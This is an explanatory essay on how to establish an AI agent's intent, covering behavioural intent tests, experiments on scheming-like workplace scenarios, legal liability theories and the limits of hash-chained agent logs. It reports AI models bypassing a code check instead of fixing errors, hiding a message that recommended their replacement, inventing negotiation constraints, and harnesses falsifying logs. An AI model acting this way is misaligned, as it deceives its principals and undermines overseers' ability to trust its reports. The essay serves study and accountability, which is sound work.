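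Here π is the agent's policy and π′ is the alternative. EU is expected utility, the agent's average score across the possible settings, weighted by their probabilities. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of settings in which those outcomes are fixed at whatever π would have produced. If Y is "the user watches" and W contains both settings, the condition holds, since 1 ≤ 1. If W contains only one setting, the condition becomes 1 ≤ ½ and fails.

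There is a second condition, minimality. Y and W must contain nothing unnecessary, so for any smaller sets Y* or W* the inequality has to fail:

*EU(π) > EU(π′, with Y\* fixed in W\*)*

In the full definition each outcome can have its own set of settings, but the principle is the same.

The minimality condition excludes side effects. Suppose addictive videos also run up the user's phone bill, which doesn't affect the recommender's score. If the high bill were certain anyway, showing the wrong genre would still earn 0, so the bill alone fails the first condition. If both the bill and the viewing were certain, showing the wrong genre would earn 1, so together they meet it. But the viewing alone also meets it, so the bill is unnecessary and doesn't count as intended.

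Lucky outcomes are excluded from intent in the same way. Suppose there is a third, equally likely setting in which the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. Showing the wrong genre now gets an average reward of one third, and making sure that users watch when awake is enough to raise this to 1. The recommender doesn't intend the sleeping user to "watch", because that would have happened whatever it showed.

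An agent can also have several reasons for one action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill the other, so testing one death at a time would suggest that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were going to happen anyway, and count every outcome in that set as intended. In this example, the set contains both deaths. Ward and colleagues adopt this idea.

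The newer definition differs from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's in what it takes to intend a particular outcome. Theirs requires the outcome to be the best one that could result from the agent's action. If a sleeping user were slightly better for the recommender than an awake one, then under their definition it would intend only the sleeping user to watch, although it has no influence over who falls asleep. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

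*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from the law rather than decision theory. In one example, an assassin fires from so far away that a hit is very unlikely, but hits the victim. The assassin still intended to shoot the victim, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because it allows any nonzero probability of success. Ashton also defines a form of intent that covers near-certain side effects, such as the deaths when someone blows up an aircraft for the insurance. Ward and colleagues' definition leaves this out and covers only what an agent is working towards, so an agent that foresees terrible damage and doesn't care may not count as intending it.

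The answer also depends on which alternative policy we choose. A recommender that always showed users their favourite genre would earn 1 too. If we compare the addictive policy with this one, the inequality holds before anything is fixed, so no outcome explains choosing addictive content over the favourite genre. The recommender has the same aim under both policies and is indifferent between helping users and hooking them. Anyone deciding whether to trust it would have to look at its methods as well as its aim.

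### Changing the situation and watching the agent

To use the inequality, an investigator has to know what the agent values and what it believes its actions will cause. Nobody can read these directly off a large model, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version. The investigator observes what the agent does, changes the situation so that a certain outcome is bound to happen, and observes again. If the agent acts differently, it intended that outcome, provided the same minimality condition holds.

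They prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two requirements. It must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses the best available policy under every possible change to its situation. It must also follow the original policy rather than the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

The proof relies partly on the fact that fixing outcomes at the values the original policy would have produced doesn't change what that policy earns. If an optimal agent then switches to the alternative, the alternative must earn at least as much, as the inequality requires. The second requirement deals with ties. Once everyone is certain to watch, the recommender earns 1 whatever it shows, so it could keep showing addictive content out of indifference, and the behavioural test would miss its intent.

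No real agent is optimal under every possible change, so the theorem justifies the test only approximately. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) suggests measuring intent by degree. An agent may fall short because its training stopped too early or because it has to balance conflicting goals, but its behaviour can still count as evidence of intent if it stays close to the best policy for reaching the outcome. This seems sensible for an agent that makes only small mistakes, but it helps less with a language model that changes its answer when someone rewords the question.

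### CoinRun and GPT-4

The first demonstrations used systems that are now old. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin had not changed the agent's behaviour, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end when a coin was directly in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

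On the original levels, both agents would run to the right and finish with the coin, so their records would look much the same. Only the changed situation shows that they had different goals. Strictly speaking, the experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour. Ward and colleagues admit that they could not feasibly check every combination of outcomes.

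They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. In another conversation, it was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

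The test went wrong in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused when the user already had the knowledge.

Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the French text was about until the user named C-4 in English, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood all along, and the mention of C-4 changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The extra sentence was supposed to change one fact about the world, but it also changed what the model recognized or how it weighed its goals.

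This problem would arise in ordinary investigations too. Suppose the sales manager's agent has sent the confidential price list to a competitor, and the company wants to know whether the agent was secretly working for the competitor or mistook the competitor's address for the auditors'. The company reruns the task with a note that the competitor already has the list. A disloyal agent would no longer have a reason to send it, but an honest agent would also stop, because it would learn from the note whose address this is. A better experiment would use a note that the auditors already have the list. The honest agent should then see no need to send anything, while the disloyal one would still have a reason to send the list.

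### What later experiments found

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the behavioural test into multiple-choice questions. In one, a user has a headache and the model might suggest a painkiller. The researchers then add that the user has already taken a painkiller. The model passes if it then suggests something else helpful, such as resting in a quiet room. Larger models did better, and the largest had nearly perfect scores for intending to help. However, the smaller models may have failed because they reasoned badly rather than because they had different aims. GPT-4 also wrote the questions and was one of the models tested.

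The same study tested whether models intended harm as a means to an end, such as spreading rumours about a boss to get the boss's job. No model consistently chose the unethical option when it was needed and dropped it when it wasn't, so none consistently intended it. Two of the Llama chat models typically chose the unethical option in both situations. The test does not classify this as intent because their behaviour did not change, which is odd, since these models chose harm even when it was unnecessary.

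AISI's study by Järviniemi and colleagues also varied the situation, but on a much larger scale. They ran 23 models through 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended its replacement. They randomly varied 12 features of each situation and collected 628,653 samples. Six features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. The other six, which included the date and instructions about how to behave, served as a comparison.

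The researchers varied whether the bad act would achieve its purpose, a strategic feature that comes close to the intent test. An agent that acts to bring about an outcome should be less likely to act when the action can't achieve it, or when the outcome is certain anyway. In the experiment, varying this feature made only a small difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences were not strongly driving the models' misbehaviour, but they warn that the cues were often subtle and that they don't know whether the models believed them.

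Models misbehaved more when their instructions gave them a goal, or when the people in the story had different goals from theirs. When either change had a clear effect, that effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, puts the size of these effects at roughly a factor of 1.5. For most models, strategic features accounted for between 30% and 70% of the explained variation in behaviour, though a different choice of features could have given a different split.

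The two findings are hard to reconcile if the models were determined schemers, because a model that cared about its goal should also care whether its action works. The models may have responded to a conflict because the story emphasised it so heavily. Some cases were also milder than they sound. Recent Claude models often failed to send an email the user had requested when they disagreed with the user's goals, but the transcripts show that they were often asking for clarification. The researchers had also adjusted the situations until misbehaviour appeared, and some models remarked that they were probably in a test.

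Small, detailed investigations can reveal more about a single behaviour. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson studied the model Kimi K2.5, which was asked to improve an email asking investors for money. While reading the company's files, it learned that the main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email. The warnings stopped entirely when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, which showed that the surveillance was the trigger. The next step was to find out which aspect of the surveillance mattered.

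Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, a far larger effect than any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together. As with Louis's bomb, testing one reason at a time can hide the others. The rate also varied by recipient. Kimi warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in only 11%. Ethical concern alone would probably have produced more even figures, and who stood to lose money seems to have influenced the model's motives. Aditya and Gerson consider such changes to the prompt by far their best way to check a hypothesis, but, as in the C-4 case, it is hard to know what a change to the prompt really changes.

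In a related case from the Alignment Forum post, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library, but the library already contained many errors, and the check blocked the model's own work. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. The researchers suspected laziness and correctly predicted that the model would take the shortcut less often if there were fewer errors to fix. They also considered whether it had misunderstood the task, but when they described the situation as someone else's, the model never advised leaving the errors alone.

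They then tested whether the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. A model that knew might try to hide the shortcut, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after doing the job properly. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, which in the post means knowingly going against what the user intended. The test could have missed misalignment if the model recognised it was being tested or was unwilling to hide what it had done. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper, uses the same approach in six simulated settings. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then change the situation to test them. Since nobody knows the true motive, they rely on several independent experiments supporting the same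 explanation.

All these experiments require the investigator to run the agent again. A developer may be able to do that if someone saved the conversation and files and the agent didn't depend on live outside services, but a stranger who receives a suspicious email from somebody else's agent cannot. Basing trust on intent is therefore more practical for the people who build and operate an agent than for the outsiders whom provenance is meant to protect.

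### Scoring how intentional an agent is

Some researchers measure how strongly a system pursues goals in general, regardless of which goals it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates this from ability by estimating what a model can do from its results on small subtasks, then measuring how fully it uses those abilities on a larger task. A weak model that uses its abilities fully can therefore be more goal-directed than a strong one that doesn't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines controlled changes to an agent's surroundings with measurements of its internal activity.

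Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a score for use in regulation and oversight. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

- purpose, or behaviour that serves a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting actions without a prompt
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
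- coherence, or consistency between means and ends

The overall score is the average of the five scores, and it places the system at one of five levels, from 0 to 4. Level 3 begins at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. In Chiappetta and Mahari's hypothetical example, a system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, so they suggest requiring the lawyer to approve important clauses. They argue that developers can choose how intentional a system is, for instance by giving it less memory or limiting how far ahead it can plan, and that systems shouldn't reach the highest levels by default.

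Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation, and it isn't yet clear whether different people would give the same system similar scores. The average can also hide important differences between systems. A system with full marks on four qualities and zero for volition would score 3.2 and reach level 3, although it never does anything unprompted. A system whose only zero was for foresight would get the same score, but it is probably much more dangerous. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend looking at the separate qualities when choosing safeguards.

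Such a score could help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent, but it doesn't identify the agent's aim. A loyal assistant and one patiently working for a competitor could both reach level 4.

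## The case from law: hold people to objective standards, or attribute intent to machines

People harmed by an agent can't learn whom to sue from a score for how intentional the agent is. Courts begin with the humans involved and ask what they wanted, knew and should have known. Lawyers have fairly exact terms for these states of mind, but developed them for cases in which a person carried out the act.

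### Five levels of fault

To convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove both a wrongful act and the mental state the offence requires, known as mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"). Many American states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. It ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability requires no proof of a mental state. It is unusual for serious crimes but common in civil claims over defective products.

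Suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent permanently deletes a client's tax records. How much the bookkeeper is to blame depends on facts this example leaves out.

| Level | What someone has to prove | A version of the story that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He acted in order to cause the harm | He wanted the records gone before an audit and worded the request so that the agent would delete them |
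| Knowledge | He was practically certain that the harm would follow | He only wanted the space, but he saw the client's folder on the deletion list and clicked "approve" |
| Recklessness | He knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it | The agent had deleted the wrong folders twice that month, and he ran it again without a backup |
| Negligence | He should have known of such a risk | He gave the agent full access to the drive and never checked whether it could delete files for good |
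| Strict liability | He caused the harm | He tested the agent and kept backups, which also failed, but the law makes anyone who stores such records answer for their loss |

The agent does the same thing in every version, and its log might look much the same. A reckless bookkeeper, unlike a negligent one, was aware of the danger. For negligence, the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care, while a client who sues for damages usually needs to show only ordinary carelessness.

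### Wanting a result and knowing it will follow

The bookkeeper who clicks "approve" has nothing against his client and would be glad if her records somehow survived. He foresees their loss as a side effect. The bookkeeper who fears the audit has direct intent, because his purpose is to destroy the records.

In much of American tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation, the difference between wanting a result and knowing it will happen hardly matters. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes a standard summary of the rule, that courts treat someone who knows a result is substantially certain "as if he had in fact desired to produce the result". Other rules require purpose. For instance, a company that distributes file-sharing software is liable for inducing copyright infringement only if it meant to promote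 infringement.

Ward and colleagues' formal definition of intent leaves out foreseen side effects, so an agent that deleted the records only to free up space would not have intended the client's loss, even if it foresaw it. A human clerk who did the same, foreseeing the loss, would have caused it knowingly. To apply legal fault to agents, a court would need a way to establish what an agent foresaw as well as what it was trying to achieve.

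### How a machine could excuse everyone

Now suppose the bookkeeper took every sensible precaution, and the agent deleted the records because it had worked out that this was the quickest way to reach its storage target. The agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. The bookkeeper didn't know what it would do, so if the offence requires knowledge, nobody has committed it.

Ayres and Balkin warn that rules based on intention might shield the use of AI from liability. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example from copyright law. A user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it sends out "ScraperBots" that copy protected material on a large scale. The copyright owner can't sue any of the bots. Direct infringement requires a voluntary act of copying, and the user only asked for a report. Contributory infringement requires knowledge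 of the copying or deliberate blindness to it. Vicarious infringement requires the right and ability to supervise the copying, which the user may not have had. The developer can argue that CreatorBot has many lawful uses, as Sony successfully argued for its video recorders in 1984.

A court need not accept all of this. A user who can read an agent's plan and stop it can arguably supervise it. Mukherjee and Chang's other example is a real case, a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang worry that blame will fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. But federal investigators had found that the probable cause was the distracted driver's failure to watch the road, so this driver was not just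 a scapegoat.

The gap is also narrower than it appears. Negligence does not require intent, and recklessness requires only awareness of a risk, even if nobody foresaw exactly how the harm would happen. The problem is serious where a rule requires more, as the rules on fraud, computer intrusion and defamation of public figures do.

### Objective standards for the people behind the agent

Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, rather than look for a state of mind in the machine. An objective standard measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking.

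Ayres and Balkin borrow partly from agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. A principal is responsible for what an agent does on the principal's behalf and for its own carelessness in training or supervising the agent. Ayres and Balkin would apply both rules to AI and add a duty for companies that host a program for others to use. Replacing a human with a machine should not lower the standard of care. If a firm owes its clients the highest level of care because it manages their money, it owes them the same care when software manages it. And if an AI agent agrees to a contract, its principal can't get out of the contract by claiming not to have known what the agent was doing.

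They take the risk-utility test from product law. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks at an acceptable cost. The bookkeeper's client could use this test against the developer, for example by showing that a 30-day recycle bin would have saved her records and cost almost nothing.

For offences that require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people behind the AI had behaved reasonably. This makes it easier to win a case about a machine than one about a person. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must show that someone accused of making threats online was at least reckless, by ignoring a known and substantial risk that others would find the words threatening. Otherwise, people might censor themselves for fear of ending up in court. Ayres and Balkin defend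 the lower standard for AI on the grounds that a language model has no such fear and no political liberty to protect.

Defamation shows how this would work. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a well-known politician's crimes, and it invents several. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model, and compare the model to a defective product rather than a bad journalist. Its designers should choose training data carefully, filter and test outputs, and keep the model up to date. Warnings to users don't excuse a poor design. A person who publishes the chatbot's answer is still subject to ordinary defamation law and must take reasonable steps to check it. Someone who set out to produce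 damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, would automatically count as acting with actual malice.

This argument is weak because the company that runs the model can be intimidated, even if the model can't. The company's cheapest way to avoid these lawsuits may be a chatbot that refuses to discuss accusations against politicians, including accurate ones. Ayres and Balkin consider the public's interest in receiving information, and reply that courts don't excuse a malicious speaker because an audience wanted to listen. That is true, but it doesn't address the accurate statements an overcautious filter would remove.

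This objection applies less to Ayres and Balkin's approach to copyright. A copyright owner can win an infringement claim without proving intent, but wilful infringement can raise damages to as much as $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin would let an AI company rely on fair use, the main American exception to copyright, only if it took reasonable steps to reduce copying. It might block outputs that reproduce long passages, screen prompts and remove material when owners ask. Courts would judge the company's precautions as a whole instead of comparing each output with each original. They point to a similar idea in a 2023 Senate bill, which would have made people strictly liable for certain breaches of securities law involving AI unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

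Mukherjee and Chang object that an AI system cannot legally be an agent, because agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship. This doesn't defeat Ayres and Balkin's argument, which needs only an analogy to agency. A more practical difficulty is that an employer is normally liable for a wrong the employee commits, and a machine with no legal duties can't commit a wrong. To address this, Ayres and Balkin would hold the AI's conduct to an objective standard and make humans responsible for meeting it.

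### Intentional conduct without a legal person

The objective approach works less well when an agent does something that looks deliberate even though everyone took care. Suppose a company's purchasing agent falsely tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price. The company had tested the agent, told it to be honest and checked samples of its messages. A supplier who sues for carelessness may well lose. If a human buyer had told the same lie, the supplier could have claimed fraud and held the company liable.

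Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), would let a court treat the lie as intentional for that claim and attribute it to the company. They argue that legal intent has never depended only on what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour would have seemed serious to a reasonable buyer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, sometimes by adding together what several employees knew.

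This doesn't make the AI a person. Gervais and Nay separate the question of status, or who has rights and legal standing, from the question of attribution, or whose act something was and whether it counts as intentional. A court could attribute intent in a contract dispute without deciding that the same system was capable of committing a crime or owning property. The company would remain the defendant. They propose five factors for deciding when to attribute intent:

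- autonomy and initiative, especially a wide gap between what people told the system to do and what it did
- goal persistence, or continuing towards an objective when obstacles arise
- inducement of reliance, for example through a design that simulates empathy or authority
- opacity, where even the designers can't explain the behaviour
- deployment context, with a lower threshold in areas such as healthcare or services for children

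Two of these factors, opacity and context, are reasons to make the defendant carry more of the risk, not evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Gervais and Nay can accept that because they regard intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, but "intentional" then means something rather different from what Ward and colleagues measure. Gervais and Nay also give the factors no weights, so two judges could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the result.

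Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on autonomy and persistence. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server while software caused missing components, permission errors and other failures. Over 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time and regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. These false claims support the worry about the purchasing agent. The persistence result is weaker evidence, because the agent had only one task and no competing goal, and an agent that simply follows instructions could behave the same way.

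Gervais and Nay's main example from litigation is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. His mother alleged that the company had designed the product to encourage such dependence and had failed to include adequate safeguards. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims and was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Gervais and Nay stress that the court reached these rulings without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person.

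But the ruling fits Ayres and Balkin's approach at least as well. The court examined the company's design choices and what the company could have foreseen, and didn't need to find that the chatbot intended anything. Mukherjee and Chang add that the decision may not help much with agents that lack humanlike features, such as the one that cleaned up the bookkeeper's drive.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They start from what was foreseeable, whereas Gervais and Nay also look at how the agent behaved, so Gervais and Nay's approach works better for an agent that persists in an unexpected lie. Their test for persistence is of little use with the chatbot that invents crimes, because the model may have had no goal beyond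 answering the question, and a duty to design the chatbot carefully would help the politician more.

Gervais and Nay reject the idea of a guilty machine in criminal law, since nobody can meaningfully blame or punish one. They would look instead at the decision to deploy it. A company that knows its agents invent facts in negotiations, and releases them into a sensitive market without safeguards, may be reckless even if it didn't foresee the particular fraud. A company that avoids testing because it suspects what it would find can also be liable, since courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Legislatures could also make reckless deployment itself an offence, as some existing laws do for endangering others even when nobody gets hurt.

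### Reading a person's fault from a system's design

Mukherjee and Chang agree that humans should be responsible, but they want courts to use the AI system as evidence about those humans. They call this Operational Agency and describe it as a "permeable" legal fiction, one that lets a court look through the machine to the people behind it, unlike a corporation, which can shield its owners. The method uses three features of the system as stand-ins for the usual elements of fault.

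Goal-directedness stands in for intent. Investigators would look at the reward function used in training, the objective written into the software or the examples used to fine-tune the model. If a developer rewarded a system for getting around copyright protections, that would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. An instruction to maximise engagement regardless of the consequences might suggest recklessness or negligence.

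Many AI systems produce risk scores or log warnings before they act, and Mukherjee and Chang treat this predictive processing as a substitute for foresight. They argue that a developer can't call a harm unforeseeable if its own system predicted it, any more than a drug company can ignore a side effect that appeared in its trials. They would extend this argument to knowledge in the training data, which seems too generous to claimants. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes descriptions of nearly every kind of harm, so by that standard a developer could have foreseen almost anything.

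Safety architecture stands in for the standard of care. Here they use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

*B < P × L*

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the bookkeeper could back up the drive for $200 a year. Without the backup, there is a 1% chance each year of a $50,000 loss that it would have prevented. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500 a year, which is more than the backup costs, so he should pay for it. If the chance were only 0.1%, the expected loss would be $50 and the formula would not require the backup.

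Mukherjee and Chang also propose graphing how each person, company and AI system contributed to the harm, to divide responsibility among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. This helps when one of them has chosen a bad objective. Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard would catch a company that trained its agent to steal, but calling that a failure of care greatly understates it, since the reward function could show that the company meant the theft to happen.

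The method is much weaker when nobody chose the goal. Mukherjee and Chang treat an AI's goals as the encoded will of its creators, but an agent can pick up a goal in training that its developer neither wanted nor knew about. Inferring the developer's intent from such a goal would be a mistake. Gervais and Nay can hold the company responsible without claiming that anyone there wanted the result.

Operational Agency adds little in other cases. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. Its sensors had tracked the person, but the software misclassified the collision and carried out its standard manoeuvre of pulling over, dragging the pedestrian along. The car's goal was harmless, so it isn't evidence of culpable intent. The failure was in a safety routine that didn't account for someone trapped underneath, and an ordinary design-defect claim could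 establish that.

### Legal duties for the agent itself

All these proposals would hold a human responsible after something has gone wrong. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes placing legal duties on AI agents directly and requiring people to build agents that obey them. An agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights. The article draws an analogy to a knife. We blame the stabber, not the knife, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

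The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principals loyally and break the law whenever the benefit outweighs the risk. A henchman might avoid petty offences, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. It would have advantages over human accomplices. It has no selfish reason to testify for a lighter sentence, its operators may be able to erase its memory, and it could hide its crimes even from its principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about them.

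This proposal has the most to offer in government. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of liability is a weak deterrent. In one fictional scenario, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A product liability claim or a ruling on attribution would do little good after his death. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse some unlawful orders, and a coup or a political murder normally requires many people to cooperate. The article suggests that anyone who wants to deploy an agent in such a role should first have to show that it follows the law.

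Many acts are illegal only if done with a certain state of mind, or mens rea, so an agent that follows the law needs some account of it. *Law-Following AI* suggests several approaches without committing to one. A court could presume that an agent knows any information in its input. It could treat the principal's instructions, or the agent's chain of thought, as evidence of the agent's intent. Or legislatures could write offences for AI agents that leave out the mental element. An agent would then break the rule on deceptive business practices if it made a false statement where a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm to follow.

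The proposal does less for the bookkeeper's client. Her records may have been lost through an honest mistake by an agent designed to follow the law, and the agent has no money to compensate her. Criminals would also prefer agents that break the law for them, if they could get them, so the article considers technical measures to keep such agents off large computing systems. Still, duties for agents could support claims against their principals. If the law required an agent not to lie to suppliers, a court could find that it had broken that duty and hold the company liable. The article presents its proposal as a complement to this kind of liability.

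### "The AI did it" as a defence

Some defendants have already tried to blame the machine. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), recounts the case and reports no example of such a defence succeeding.

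Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared shortly before the bill passed, illustrates the rule with a hypothetical company. XYZ Corp. sells navigation software for driverless cars but skips some safety tests to save money, including those around construction zones. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. In an ordinary negligence case, a defendant can try to show that an independent event broke the causal chain between its carelessness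 and the injury. Under the new law, XYZ can't present the AI's decision to accelerate as such an event.

The pedestrian still has to prove that XYZ was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. TechNet, an industry group, had feared that the bill would create strict liability by preventing companies from arguing about foreseeability and the care they had taken. The final text expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which answers most of TechNet's objection. It also means that a company, though barred from arguing that its agent acted alone, can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That argument will become harder to sustain as developers and researchers publish more about how agents misbehave.

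The statute doesn't fill the gap in mens rea either. It removes a defense in civil actions but doesn't supply a mental state where a claim requires one. A politician suing over a chatbot's false accusations of crime would still have to prove actual malice. In this respect, California hasn't gone as far as Ayres and Balkin would like.

Other lawmakers have taken different approaches. Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho and Utah that deny AI legal personhood, which would make Air Canada's argument hard to make there. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on the same day as California's rule, and the law firm Baker Botts contrasts the two because liability under the Texas act depends on intentional misconduct. The European Commission proposed but later withdrew a directive that would have let courts in certain AI cases presume that a fault had caused the harm unless the defendant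 showed otherwise.

A victim can use any of these rules only after finding someone to sue. If MJ Rathbun's operator had lived in California, the new law would have stopped the operator from blaming the agent for the attack on Scott Shambaugh, but only once Shambaugh had discovered who the operator was.

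## Can a log prove that an agent kept to the rules?

When a victim does find an agent's operator, the operator will probably produce the agent's log as proof of its good conduct, which may include claims that a person approves every payment or that the agent never opens files outside its own folder. Supporters of provenance expect records to settle such questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. Whether a log allows this depends largely on who wrote it.

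### What a hash chain protects

A hash chain ties each entry in a log to all the entries before it. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions on agents' actions, uses a typical version. Leaving out some details, the hash stored with entry number *i* is:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)*

H is the hash function, rᵢ is the content of the entry, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data before hashing. Suppose a log has 100 entries and someone later changes the recipient in entry 40. To hide the change, they have to replace the hashes of entries 40 through 100.

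A culprit who controls the log can recompute all 61 hashes and, with the signing key, sign the new version. The usual remedy is a checkpoint, in which the operator regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as a timestamping service. A rewritten chain would no longer match that hash. With signatures and outside checkpoints, an auditor can be confident who submitted the entries and that nobody has changed them since.

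None of this detects an action that nobody recorded. If the agent sends an email after writing entry 40 and doesn't log it, the next entry links to entry 40 and the whole chain still verifies. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the gap, because the missing email never received a number. A log can therefore have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, without being complete, meaning that every action has an entry.

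Builders of these logs disagree about how much to claim. *Mandato* says an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". That claim is reasonable for requests that pass through its checks, since each one produces an entry, but it can't cover actions that take another route. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar log but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that every event will reach it.

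An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model, calls tools for it and records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding tool, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had falsified the records before hashing them.

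Logs can also have gaps when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* describes a reported flaw that let users summarise files without creating an audit log entry.

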